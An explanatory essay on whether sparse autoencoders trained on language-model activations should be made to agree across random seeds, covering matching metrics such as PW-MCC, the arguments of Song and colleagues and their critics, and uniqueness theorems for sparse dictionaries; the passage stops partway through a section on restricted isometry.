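# Should sparse autoencoders be trained to agree across runs, or should their non-uniqueness be accepted?

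## What a sparse autoencoder learns and how two runs are compared

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, to split that activity into parts a person can interpret, called features. A good feature responds to one recognisable thing, such as the colour yellow or the curly brace that opens a function in computer code. SAEs are a standard tool of mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain a network's behaviour from the computations inside it. Training starts from random weights, which are set by a number called the random seed. Two runs that differ only in the seed often end with different sets of features. Some researchers want to make the runs agree, while others expect the disagreement and would rather work with several sets at once.

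### Activations, neurons and directions

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer it computes a list of numbers for every token, called an activation vector. In Pythia-160M, a small open model common in SAE experiments, that vector has 768 entries. Researchers often collect these vectors from the residual stream, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes as the shared channel of a transformer, the architecture behind current language models. Each layer takes its input from the stream and adds its output back, so the stream at any depth is the sum of what earlier layers have added.

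A typical neuron, or unit, in a language model is polysemantic, meaning that it responds to several unrelated things. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a neuron that fires for city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names, depending on the context. This is why interpreting a language model one neuron at a time, by looking at which inputs give each neuron a large value, mostly fails.

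The usual explanation comes from *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage et al., 2022), which trained tiny networks to store five features in two dimensions. Two dimensions have room for only two directions at right angles, but when each feature was rarely active, the networks stored more than two features by using directions that were not all at right angles. This is called superposition. Reading out one feature then also picks up some of the others, but this interference does little harm as long as few features are active together. On this account, the natural unit of a network is a direction in activation space, which need not line up with a neuron, and an SAE is a method for finding these directions.

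### Encoder, decoder and loss

An SAE has two halves. The encoder turns an activation vector into a list of feature activations, nearly all of them zero, and the decoder rebuilds the vector from that list. In the baseline version that Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, describe, the two steps are

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\mathrm{enc}}(x - b_{\mathrm{pre}}) + b_{\mathrm{enc}}\big)$$

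$$\hat{x} = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,z + b_{\mathrm{pre}} = b_{\mathrm{pre}} + \sum_{i=1}^{n} z_i w_i$$

Here $x$ is the activation vector, with $d$ entries, and $n$ is the number of features, normally much larger than $d$. The encoder matrix $W_{\mathrm{enc}}$ has one row per feature, and the product of that row with the input gives a score for how strongly the feature is present. The vector $b_{\mathrm{pre}}$ is an offset common to all inputs, while $b_{\mathrm{enc}}$ shifts each feature's score up or down. ReLU replaces negative scores with zero. The result $z$ is the code, and its entry $z_i$ is the activation of feature $i$. Column $i$ of the decoder matrix $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$ is the decoder vector $w_i$, the direction that feature $i$ adds to the reconstruction $\hat{x}$. Together, the decoder vectors form the dictionary.

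Training adjusts the weights to lower a loss, averaged over many activation vectors:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the sum of the feature activations, multiplied by a constant $\lambda$ that the researcher sets; a larger $\lambda$ gives sparser codes and a worse reconstruction. Penalising the number of active features would be more direct, but that count has a slope of zero almost everywhere, as Barez and colleagues point out, so gradient descent cannot use it. The sum has a usable slope, but penalising it also shrinks the activations of features that should be strongly on.

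The TopK SAE avoids the problem by fixing the number of active features in advance. Gao and colleagues write it as

$$z = \mathrm{TopK}\big(W_{\mathrm{enc}}(x - b_{\mathrm{pre}})\big), \qquad \mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2$$

where TopK keeps the $k$ largest scores and sets the rest to zero. The decoder stays as it was, and the loss needs no sparsity term. For a sense of scale, Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained TopK SAEs on Pythia-160M with 16,384 features and, in one setting, $k = 20$. Each vector of 768 numbers becomes a weighted sum of 20 decoder vectors out of 16,384. The usual measure of how good the sum is, explained variance, is one minus the ratio of the squared reconstruction error to the squared error of always guessing the average activation.

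For example, a two-dimensional dictionary with no offset might have three decoder vectors, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The activation (1.6, 0.8) is the first vector plus the third, so its code is (1, 0, 1). It is also 1.6 times the first plus 0.8 times the second, which gives the code (1.6, 0.8, 0). Both codes reconstruct the activation exactly and use two features. Such ties are possible whenever there are more decoder vectors than dimensions, though under certain conditions sparsity is enough to rule them out.

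### Changes that make no difference

The order of the features doesn't affect what an SAE computes. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) illustrates this with a shuffled SAE. Permuting the rows of the encoder and rearranging the decoder columns to match produces a new SAE that has the same features and computes the same function. Yet comparing the two SAEs index by index, feature 1 with feature 1 and so on, would show almost no resemblance.

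The length of a decoder vector is just as arbitrary. In the small dictionary above, replacing (0.6, 0.8) with (1.2, 1.6) and halving that feature's activation leaves the reconstruction unchanged. A baseline SAE could therefore push the sparsity penalty towards zero without making any code sparser, by shrinking every activation and lengthening every decoder vector to compensate. *Aligned Training* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) lists the two usual remedies: holding every decoder vector at length one, or multiplying each activation by the length of its decoder vector inside the penalty. In a TopK SAE, rescaling a feature's score can change the reconstruction by moving the feature into or out of the top $k$, but the direction of its decoder vector still identifies the feature.

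Whether a difference in sign matters is less clear. If activations could be negative, reversing the signs of both a decoder vector and its activation would also leave the sum unchanged, so theorems about dictionaries treat opposite vectors as equivalent. In most SAEs, activations can't be negative, so a vector and its opposite are different features, but the main agreement score still ignores sign.

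### Matching features across runs

Since order and length are arbitrary, researchers have to pair features by direction. The standard measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two decoder vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. Researchers then choose between two pairing rules.

Hungarian matching pairs the features of two dictionaries one-to-one so that their total similarity is as high as possible. Its running time grows with the cube of the dictionary size. Song and colleagues needed a few hours on a multi-core processor to match dictionaries of 65,536 features.

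Nearest-neighbour matching, also known as maximum cosine matching, finds the most similar vector in the other dictionary for each feature. It needs much less computation and gives each feature its own score, but several features can end up with the same partner, and the average can depend on which dictionary one starts from. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, use it to estimate a reappearance probability. They train many SAEs, pick one, and calculate for each of its features the share of other runs that contain a close match. They class a feature as stable if that share is at least 95% and as unstable if it is at most 5%.

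The choice of matching rule seems to matter little. When Gerasimov and colleagues replaced nearest-neighbour matching with Hungarian matching, the two sets of matched features overlapped by about 98%. Paulo and Belrose also found that the fraction of shared features stayed essentially the same.

The common cut-off for "close" is a cosine of 0.7. This is well above chance, since the nearest of 16,384 random directions in 768 dimensions would typically have a cosine of only about 0.15. But it is a lenient standard for calling two features the same, because vectors with a cosine of 0.7 are 46 degrees apart and each accounts for only about half of the other's squared length. The cut-off is also a convention. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) uses thresholds set after exploratory analysis to identify which features of a large SAE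 are missing from a smaller one. The threshold is 0.7 for SAEs trained on the language model GPT-2 and 0.4 for SAEs trained on Google's Gemma 2.

Definitions of a shared feature differ in strictness too. Paulo and Belrose match both encoder and decoder vectors, and count a feature as shared only if both matchings give it the same partner with a cosine of at least 0.7. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) reports this count alongside two looser scores: the average nearest-neighbour cosine and the fraction of features whose nearest neighbour exceeds 0.7. Percentages from different papers are comparable only if the papers define a shared feature in comparable ways.

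### PW-MCC and a three-vector example

The score at the centre of the debate is the pairwise dictionary mean correlation coefficient, or PW-MCC, which Song and colleagues propose as a standard. For two dictionaries $A$ and $B$ with decoder vectors $a_1, \dots, a_n$ and $b_1, \dots, b_n$,

$$\text{PW-MCC}(A, B) = \frac{1}{n}\,\max_{\pi}\,\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{\lvert a_i \cdot b_{\pi(i)} \rvert}{\lVert a_i \rVert\,\lVert b_{\pi(i)} \rVert}$$

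where $\pi$ ranges over all one-to-one pairings. The maximum deals with order, division by the lengths deals with scale, and the absolute value deals with sign. With more than two runs, one averages over all pairs of runs. In synthetic experiments, where the researcher has built the data from a known dictionary, the same formula can compare a learned dictionary with the true one; that version is the ground-truth score, GT-MCC.

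PW-MCC is easy to misread as a percentage of shared features. Suppose run A has learned (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), and run B has learned (0, 1), (0.8, −0.6) and (1, 0). The absolute cosines are:

| | B: (0, 1) | B: (0.8, −0.6) | B: (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: (1, 0) | 0 | 0.8 | 1 |
| A: (0, 1) | 1 | 0.6 | 0 |
| A: (0.6, 0.8) | 0.8 | 0 | 0.6 |

Two of the three vectors, (1, 0) and (0, 1), are identical in both runs. Matching each with its copy leaves (0.6, 0.8) with (0.8, −0.6), which are perpendicular, so the total is 2 and the average is 0.67. The Hungarian algorithm finds a higher total without one of the exact matches. It keeps (0, 1) with (0, 1), pairs (1, 0) with (0.8, −0.6) for 0.8, and pairs (0.6, 0.8) with (1, 0) for 0.6. The total is 2.4 and the PW-MCC is 0.80. Giving up the match on (0, 1) instead can produce the same total.

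PW-MCC is an average similarity, so a score of 0.80 does not mean that 80% of the features are shared. In this example, 67% of the vectors are identical. The same score could come from two dictionaries in which four fifths of the features are identical and the rest perpendicular, or in which every feature is 37 degrees off. Other scores also differ for these three vectors. The nearest-neighbour average is 0.93, and the fraction above the 0.7 threshold is two thirds under Hungarian matching and 100% under nearest-neighbour matching. Three vectors in a plane are crowded, and the close agreement between the two rules on real SAEs suggests that exact matches are rarely broken there, but the difference between an average and a fraction applies to dictionaries of any size.

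### Four ways to prioritise consistency

Calls to "prioritise" cross-run consistency, the degree to which independent runs learn the same dictionary, can ask for quite different things.

The mildest response is to report how well runs agree, without changing the SAEs themselves. Song and colleagues want PW-MCC published alongside reconstruction and sparsity, above all by people who design SAEs, benchmark them or release them for others to use. For a one-off study, they accept leaving it out if the researchers state this as a limitation. *PhysSAE* (2026), a study of networks that solve physics equations, compares three SAEs for each network and reports the mean and median cosine similarity after one-to-one matching, along with the fraction of pairs above 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9.

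A researcher can also use agreement between runs to choose hyperparameters. Reconstruction improves whenever $k$ goes up, so reconstruction error alone is not enough to choose $k$. Song and colleagues trained runs in the ordinary way with values from 20 to 640, then kept the value with the highest PW-MCC.

Brzozowski and Chung go further by changing the architecture. They rewrite the encoder so that the inner product of each feature's encoder row and decoder vector is exactly 1, which limits how far the two can diverge, as they can in ordinary training. The runs share no information, but the hope is that this constraint will make them differ less.

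Finally, agreement can go into the loss. Marks, Paren and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Neural Network Interpretability with Feature-Aligned Sparse Autoencoders*, train $N$ SAEs side by side and add the penalty

$$\frac{\alpha}{\binom{N}{2}} \sum_{i<j} \big(1 - \mathrm{MMCS}(W^{(i)}, W^{(j)})\big)$$

where $W^{(i)}$ is the weight matrix of the $i$-th SAE, MMCS is the average nearest-neighbour cosine between two such matrices, and $\alpha$ sets the weight of the penalty. The SAEs are then no longer independent, since each one trains partly to resemble the others. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, an earlier version of their paper, called consistency an essential evaluation criterion and a research priority, but argued that good architecture and training could achieve it without explicit alignment of this kind.

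Much of the interest in agreement comes from the hope of finding a canonical dictionary, a single correct list of a network's features. Should researchers train SAEs so that independent runs converge on one dictionary, or accept that several dictionaries can describe the same activations equally well and report results across a family of them?

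## The argument for making agreement between runs a standard

Song and colleagues made the main case for a consistency standard in May 2025 and published a revised version at the July 2026 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL). In both versions, they ask researchers to measure agreement between runs but do not make it a term in the loss.

### From a research priority to a reported score

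In 2025, Song and colleagues described consistency as a prerequisite for the scientific validity of SAE features. By 2026, they were asking for a consistency score to be reported "alongside reconstruction and sparsity", which is an easier request to comply with.

They recommend measuring PW-MCC when the SAE itself is the product. This requires at least two runs of the same configuration, and in their experience two or three give a stable average. Someone who applies an established architecture to a single question may do better to use the extra computation for longer training or a wider hyperparameter search.

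The theoretical claims became more cautious too. In 2025 the paper said that TopK training directly optimises for the conditions of a uniqueness theorem. In 2026 it added that researchers can't check one of those conditions on real activations, so a high score there is evidence of approximate consistency, not a guarantee. The conclusion of the ACL version still calls high consistency an "achievable and necessary standard", which goes well beyond asking researchers to report a number.

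In 2025, Song and colleagues listed "explicit consistency regularizers", extra terms in the loss that reward agreement, among their ideas for future work. They also criticised the existing example, the penalty that Marks and colleagues use, for addressing the effect of inconsistency and not its causes. The ACL version of the paper no longer mentions regularisers in its future work. Neither version gives the further argument needed to justify including agreement in the loss.

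### Reasons to want agreement

The argument from reproducibility is that a finding about a network should survive a repetition of the procedure that produced it, and that the random seed is an arbitrary part of that procedure. A feature found under only one seed may therefore be a product of the run, and a researcher shouldn't present it as a fact about the network without checking. The check has to concern that particular feature, because two dictionaries with a PW-MCC of 0.80 may not both contain it. In 2025, Song and colleagues added the case of an organisation that trains an SAE on private data and publishes only the dictionary and its explanations. Outsiders then have few other checks, but if the organisation can show that a feature recurs across runs, they have some reason to think that it reflects the data.

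SAE designers also need a way to tell better SAEs from worse ones. Reconstruction error alone can't do this, and designs with similar reconstruction can differ widely in how well their runs agree. The case for PW-MCC also depends on the score tracking something worth having. For evidence of this, Song and colleagues rely on synthetic data, in which PW-MCC followed the recovery of the true features during training. Some of the alternatives to PW-MCC are poor. Chanin, in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, audited SAEBench, the usual suite of SAE tests, and concluded that researchers should stop using two of its measures. But agreement scores can also mislead. *Ablating Archetypes* (2026) re-examines archetypal SAEs, a design known for its stability, and points out that the runs in the comparison all started from the same decoder weights, so their agreement at the end of training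 doesn't show that training brought them together.

A third argument is that agreement would save labour, since people and language models put a lot of work into labelling features. If features match across SAEs, the labels carry over and later researchers can refine them; otherwise each new SAE needs labelling from scratch. This matters most when someone trains a replacement, since until then everyone can download the same published dictionary. But the usual reasons for training a replacement are new data, a different dictionary size or a new language model, and PW-MCC between seeds doesn't measure whether features match across any of these changes. Song and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test changes of data or model.

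A close match between decoder vectors also does not guarantee that two features do the same job. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) recommends also reporting an output test, which compares the effects of removing each of the two matched features. In DINOv2, an image model, a larger share of matched pairs passed at layer 11 than at layer 6. It is not yet known whether a feature that passes also keeps its label in the other run.

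Finally, many downstream methods assume that individual features are well defined. Steering strengthens or weakens a feature to change a model's behaviour, unlearning and bias removal suppress unwanted features, and stitching combines features from different SAEs. Song and colleagues argue that if the features depend on the seed, the results may too. This is hard to dispute for stitching, which needs features that match. For the other methods, whether the seed matters depends on what is being claimed. If suppressing a feature from one run stops a model from giving dangerous advice, tests of the model's behaviour can confirm this whether or not the feature appears in other runs. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) concludes that functional behaviour does not guarantee reproducible features, so the successful intervention isn't enough to show that the model has a distinct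 internal unit for dangerous advice.

### Is agreement a "bare minimum"?

Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, go further and call identifiability a "bare minimum" for certain applications. They define an SAE as identifiable if independent runs on unlimited data would produce nearly the same dictionary and codes, apart from order and sign. They include the codes because runs with similar dictionaries can still produce different codes. In ordinary TopK SAEs trained on Pythia-160M, matched decoder vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.81, but the sets of features that two runs activated on the same input overlapped by only about 40%.

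They argue that mechanistic interpretability tries to uncover how a network works, on the assumption that there is a true mechanism. If two SAEs yield different candidate mechanisms, they "surely cannot both be correct". They conclude that a method whose runs disagree is not a reliable way to find the true mechanism.

Part of this is plain geometry. Suppose that there is one true dictionary $D^*$ and that two runs, with their features suitably reordered, both land within a distance $\epsilon$ of it. Then

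$$\lVert D - D' \rVert \le \lVert D - D^* \rVert + \lVert D^* - D' \rVert \le 2\epsilon$$

If the runs are further apart than $2\epsilon$, at least one of them is more than $\epsilon$ from the true features, although we can't tell which from the distance alone. Two runs that agree can still both be wrong. The reasoning also assumes a dictionary of the right size. In one synthetic test by Song and colleagues, SAEs with twice as many features as the data recovered the true features well but agreed noticeably less with each other.

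It is less clear that different dictionaries always conflict. Nelson and colleagues give a relevant example in their proof that codes can vary even when the dictionary is fixed. It uses a plane with the axes (1, 0) and (0, 1), plus two vectors that point along (2, 1) and (1, 2). The point (3, 3) is three steps along each axis, but it is also (2, 1) plus (1, 2). Both descriptions use two features and leave no error. If activations may be negative, as in the proof, either pair can describe every point in the plane.

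If one run learns the axes and another learns the other pair, both dictionaries correctly describe the plane in which the activations vary. They conflict only if we also claim that each dictionary's two vectors are the units the network computes with. Real SAEs seem to contain such cases. Gerasimov and colleagues found that unstable features reflect low-dimensional subspaces that do recur across runs.

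Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) give a broader reply from the philosophy of science in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*. They question the assumption that a network has one true decomposition, and would judge a decomposition by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention. Biologists likewise study cells, organs and whole organisms without deciding which level is the real one. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) makes the related formal point that an interpretation depends on the chosen level of abstraction.

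This reply doesn't fit random seeds very well. Two runs with the same data, dictionary size and sparsity describe the network at the same level and serve the same purpose. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) call explanations "incompatible" only if they share a goal and a way of simplifying but propose different algorithms, or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network. Two such SAE runs share both. To show that they are compatible, one has to find the structure they have in common, like the plane in the example, rather than just appeal to pluralism.

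The "bare minimum" holds for some claims and not for others. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) calls identifiability the empirical precondition for realist claims, which are claims to have found the algorithm that a network actually implements. A researcher who says that a particular decoder vector is one of the network's own units is making a realist claim, so that vector has to recur across runs. A claim that a certain subspace matters requires only the subspace to recur, not the individual vectors in it. Song and colleagues match individual vectors because the comparison is tractable and connects to existing theorems, but they accept that subspace or functional equivalence may suit other purposes better.

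### Objections and replies

Song and colleagues answer four objections, in almost the same words in both versions. The most basic objection is that consistency is unachievable because, as Paulo and Belrose hold, SAE features are just a useful way of dividing activation space. Song and colleagues reply that TopK SAEs reached a PW-MCC of about 0.80 on language-model activations, and that even a pragmatic decomposition is more useful when it is stable.

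This answer to the practical worry is only partly convincing. The hyperparameters of each design were chosen for the highest PW-MCC, so 0.80 is close to a best case for that setting. Using a stricter definition of agreement and a much larger dictionary, Paulo and Belrose found that two runs on Llama 3 8B shared only 30% of their features, and that agreement fell as dictionaries grew. Later methods may close some of the gap. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) replaces the usual encoder with a separate search for a sparse code for each input, and reports better results than existing SAEs on synthetic and real data.

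A high score doesn't address the theoretical side of the objection. When many explanations fit, runs of one method may agree simply because the method favours one of them. Méloux and colleagues trained a tiny network to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true, and listed every explanation that met the field's usual criteria. They found 85 subnetworks that reproduced the behaviour perfectly, with an average of more than 500 valid interpretations each.

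Others object that interpretability can be good enough without perfect consistency, and that too much concern for stability could stifle exploration. Song and colleagues agree that exploratory work on a single run has value. They demand consistency only for claims that aim at scientific robustness, such as those about causes or safety. Researchers making such claims, they argue, should define how much stability is enough and verify that they have it. This addresses the worry about exploration, but they don't propose a threshold, and it is hard to see what value of PW-MCC would support a safety claim. If the claim depends on three features, the reappearance probabilities of those three would be far more informative than an average over 16,384.

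Even if circuits, the larger mechanisms that features make up, matter more than the features themselves, a circuit is suspect when the features it is built from change between runs. In *PhysSAE*, SAE features matched poorly across seeds, with an average cosine of about 0.35, while a measure of how localised causal effects are remained stable. This doesn't show that different dictionaries lead to the same circuit, because the measure was stable across retrained physics networks, not across several SAEs trained on one network. Stable features would, however, remove only one source of doubt about circuits. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varies seven choices in circuit analysis and finds that the evidence for a circuit does not survive reasonable changes to them.

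The remaining objection is that the field will converge on more consistent methods without any special push. Song and colleagues answer that instability often goes unreported and that common metrics and benchmarks would speed up progress. Since the first version of their paper, several groups have measured agreement between runs, but in different ways. Brzozowski and Chung average nearest-neighbour cosines, *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* reports three different scores, and Nelson and colleagues compare codes as well as dictionaries. These studies all try to make SAEs more stable, so they reveal little about what ordinary SAE studies report. But their differences support the narrower point that interest in consistency doesn't by itself produce a common measure.

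### Faithfulness and rare features

Song and colleagues state that consistency is no substitute for faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation reflects what the network does. For example, a procedure that ignored the network and returned the same list of directions every time would have a PW-MCC of 1. They warn that people might take a high score as a guarantee of truth and place too much trust in flawed explanations, especially in fields such as medicine and law.

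They also concede that the score may favour frequent patterns over rare ones. In their own runs on Pythia-160M, matched features had an average cosine of 0.51 in the rarest group, compared with 0.96 in the most frequent group. They warn that researchers could therefore overlook, for example, minority groups, low-resource languages and infrequent behaviours. This is a drawback for safety work, where the behaviour an auditor is looking for may be one the model rarely shows.

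Important features can be unstable too. Gerasimov and colleagues found that stable features carry most of the signal that matters for reconstruction and prediction, which suggests that instability is mostly confined to features of little consequence. But *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that, across five models, two runs shared on average only 5–11% of the 50 most important features, compared with 47–63% of the whole dictionary. The study attributes this to a few extremely large activations, which stretch the data along one direction that each run covers with a different set of features. In 2025, Song and colleagues suggested publishing consistency scores together with feature frequency. That would expose instability among rare features, but researchers would also have to break the scores down by importance to find it among the most important ones.

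## Theorems on when a sparse dictionary is unique

Agreement between runs reveals something about the activations only if no other dictionary would fit them as well, and proving that requires a theorem. Mathematicians proved such theorems for sparse coding, an older, related method, years before anyone trained SAEs on language models. The theorems apply only to sparse codes, because without that restriction a dictionary with more vectors than dimensions could never be unique.

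### The spark condition

A dictionary $D$ satisfies the spark condition at sparsity $k$ if two different codes with at most $k$ active features never produce the same activation. For all such codes $z$ and $z'$,

$$Dz = Dz' \;\Rightarrow\; z = z'$$

An equivalent test is whether every set of up to $2k$ decoder vectors is linearly independent, meaning that no vector in the set is a weighted sum of the others. The number is $2k$ because the difference between two $k$-sparse codes has at most $2k$ non-zero entries. The vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8) from the first section fail the test for $k = 2$, which is why the activation (1.6, 0.8) had two codes. They pass for $k = 1$ because no two of them are parallel.

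Realistic SAEs have more than enough dimensions to satisfy the condition. With $k = 64$, it concerns sets of 128 vectors, and the activations of Pythia-160M have 768 dimensions. Garfinkle and Hillar (2016), in *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation*, show that almost every dictionary satisfies the condition if there are at least $2k$ dimensions. However, a trained dictionary isn't a random one, and checking a particular dictionary is NP-hard, so no efficient general method is known. The condition is also all-or-nothing, so two almost parallel vectors satisfy it just as two perpendicular ones do.

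### Why only one dictionary fits

The uniqueness result that Song and colleagues use comes from Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, which appeared in a journal in 2015. Fix the number of features $n$ and the sparsity $k$. There is then a list of

$$N = k\binom{n}{k}^2$$

sparse codes, which Song and colleagues call the witness set, with the following property. Suppose that a dictionary $D$ satisfies the spark condition and turns these codes into activations. If another dictionary of $n$ vectors reproduces all the activations exactly, with at most $k$ active features each, it must be $D$ itself, apart from the order and scale of the vectors. The codes must match in the same way. Song and colleagues state the theorem for two dictionaries that both satisfy the spark condition. The original requires this only of the dictionary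 that generated the data, so it rules out more rivals.

In the simplest case, $k = 1$, each activation is a multiple of a single decoder vector, so the data lie on $n$ lines through the origin. Another dictionary of $n$ vectors that represents the data equally sparsely needs a vector along each line, so it must use the same $n$ directions.

For larger $k$, the data lie on $k$-dimensional subspaces, one for each combination of $k$ features. The witness set puts $k\binom{n}{k}$ activations on each subspace. The rival dictionary has only $\binom{n}{k}$ combinations, so by the pigeonhole principle at least $k$ of these activations must share one. Hillar and Sommer choose the codes so that any $k$ activations on a subspace are linearly independent. The $k$ that share a combination therefore span the subspace, and the rival's $k$ vectors in that combination must span it too. Both dictionaries therefore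 have the same subspaces.

The individual vectors lie where the pieces intersect. With three vectors in three-dimensional space and $k = 2$, the plane through vectors 1 and 2 meets the plane through vectors 1 and 3 in the line along vector 1. For larger $k$, repeated intersections remove one dimension at a time until only lines are left.

This also explains why uniqueness fails when two features are always active together. The data then determine the plane the two vectors span but not the vectors themselves, because no second plane intersects it along either one. If activations may be negative, any two non-parallel vectors in the plane can replace them. A feature is identified by the different combinations in which it occurs.

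### What a TopK SAE has to satisfy

To apply the theorem to a TopK SAE, Song and colleagues list a set of sufficient conditions:

- Each code has at most $k$ active features, which TopK ensures by construction.
- The reconstruction error is zero, or close to it.
- Codes survive a round trip: decoding any $k$-sparse code and encoding the result gives back the same code, at least approximately.
- The data are varied enough to contain the witness set.

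The round trip implies the spark condition. If two codes $z$ and $z'$ decoded to the same activation, the encoder would have to return both for that one input, so $z$ and $z'$ must be equal.

But an ordinary SAE can't satisfy the round-trip condition exactly. *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt, 2024) proves that a linear map followed by a nonlinearity can't recover every $k$-sparse code when there are more features than dimensions. For a TopK SAE with $k \ge 2$, this can be shown with a little algebra. Decoding $z$ and encoding the result gives the scores $W_{\mathrm{enc}}W_{\mathrm{dec}}z$, and the scores of the active features must equal their activations for all values of those activations. Each feature must therefore contribute exactly its activation to its own score and nothing to the score of any feature that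 can be active alongside it. If every combination can occur, $W_{\mathrm{enc}}W_{\mathrm{dec}}$ must be the $n \times n$ identity matrix, which has rank $n$. This is impossible because the rank of $W_{\mathrm{enc}}W_{\mathrm{dec}}$ can't exceed the number of dimensions, which is less than $n$.

The proof by O'Neill and colleagues concerns the worst case, and they point out that a one-pass encoder can still recover most codes under suitable assumptions about which ones occur. Even when the encoder fails the round trip, the dictionary can satisfy the spark condition, which involves only the decoder. The failure just removes a convenient way to verify that condition.

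### How many activations are enough

The size of the witness set grows extremely fast. With 16 features and $k = 3$, there are 560 possible combinations, and $3 \times 560^2 = 940{,}800$. With 16,384 features and $k = 64$, the number is about $10^{363}$. Later and more specialised versions of the theorem need fewer codes:

| Guarantee | 16 features, $k=3$ | 16,384 features, $k=64$ |
|---|---|---|
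| Hillar and Sommer, fixed list of codes for any suitable dictionary | 940,800 | about $10^{363}$ |
| Garfinkle and Hillar, fixed list with fewer combinations | 17,936 | about $10^{187}$ |
| Hillar and Sommer, $k+1$ random codes for each combination, given one dictionary | 2,240 | about $10^{182}$ |

Song and colleagues used the small case for a synthetic test with 50,000 random activations. That is far fewer than 940,800, but it gives about 89 activations per combination, and the random version needs only four. Their data therefore almost certainly determined the dictionary, and their TopK SAEs recovered it almost perfectly.

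A large SAE can't realistically meet the conditions for any version of the guarantee. The Pythia-160M runs used 500 million tokens, which is less than $10^9$. That may still be enough for a unique dictionary, because the conditions are sufficient but not necessary. The pigeonhole argument has to rule out even a rival dictionary that spreads the activations over its combinations in the most awkward way possible. In Garfinkle and Hillar's simulations of small examples, the probability of success quickly approached one with only a small fraction of the sample size in their theorem.

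They also show that a dictionary can be unique even if most combinations of features never occur. Suppose 16 features form a four-by-four grid, and features are active together only when they share a row or column. These eight combinations, of the 1,820 possible sets of four, can be enough because each feature is the only one that its row and column share. Uniqueness in a real dataset depends on whether its features occur apart from one another in this way. If two features always occur together, more tokens of the same kind won't help.

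Garfinkle and Hillar extend the result to noisy data. If the error is small enough, the dictionaries can differ by at most an amount proportional to it. They also allow the learned dictionary to be too large, but the guarantee then covers fewer of the true vectors. In the grid example, a dictionary of 18 vectors is certain to contain at least 14 of the 16 true ones, up to noise, but for a dictionary of 32 the guarantee covers none. This is a serious gap, because nobody knows how many features a language model has. The weaker guarantee for larger dictionaries is consistent with the synthetic result in the previous section, where SAEs with twice as many features as the data agreed less with one another.

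### One dictionary, several codes

Identifiability, as Nelson and colleagues define it, covers the codes as well as the dictionary. Formally, let $f$ and $f'$ be the encoders of two independently trained SAEs, and $D$ and $D'$ their dictionaries. The SAE is nearly identifiable if, with unlimited data, some reordering and change of signs $\Pi$ gives

$$\lVert f(x) - \Pi f'(x)\rVert \le \epsilon_z \quad\text{and}\quad \lVert D - D'\Pi^{\top}\rVert \le \epsilon_D$$

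for almost every input $x$. The same $\Pi$ has to work for all inputs. The definition doesn't mention a true dictionary, so researchers can estimate both differences on real activations. It also sets no upper limit on $\epsilon_z$ and $\epsilon_D$, which makes near-identifiability a matter of degree.

Their impossibility theorem concerns the codes. There is a dictionary such that, for any continuous encoder that reconstructs the data to within some error, another does equally well but activates different features on some inputs. In the proof, the first $k$ decoder vectors are coordinate axes, and all the others lie in the $k$-dimensional space that these axes span. Two of the others share a plane with the last two of these axes, which creates the ambiguity already seen with (2, 1) and (1, 2).

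This dictionary is very different from a trained one. With $k = 20$, it would cover only 20 of the 768 dimensions of Pythia-160M and reconstruct almost nothing. The alternative encoder also needs negative activations, and it doesn't have to be a single linear map followed by TopK. The theorem proves that a perfect PW-MCC doesn't guarantee matching codes, but it doesn't establish the abstract's broader claim that SAEs are highly unstable in theory.

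Codes can be ambiguous in less contrived dictionaries too, even if no activation is negative. Take four decoder vectors of length one in three dimensions, with $k = 2$:

$$a = (1, 0, 0),\quad b = (0, 1, 0),\quad c = \left(\tfrac12, \tfrac12, \tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}\right),\quad e = \left(\tfrac12, \tfrac12, -\tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}\right)$$

Both $a + b$ and $c + e$ equal (1, 1, 0). Two runs could each learn exactly these four vectors, for a PW-MCC of 1, and still encode this activation using no features in common. Exact ties occur only along one line, but allowing some error widens the ambiguous region. For example, the activation (1, 1, 0.1) is an exact combination of $c$ and $e$, but $a + b$ misses it by only 0.1.

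### Restricted isometry

The spark condition would flag this dictionary, but it can't measure how close a dictionary comes to such a tie. The restricted isometry property can. It requires a constant $\delta < 1$ such that

$$(1-\delta)\lVert z\rVert^2 \le \lVert Dz\rVert^2 \le (1+\delta)\lVert z\rVert^2$$

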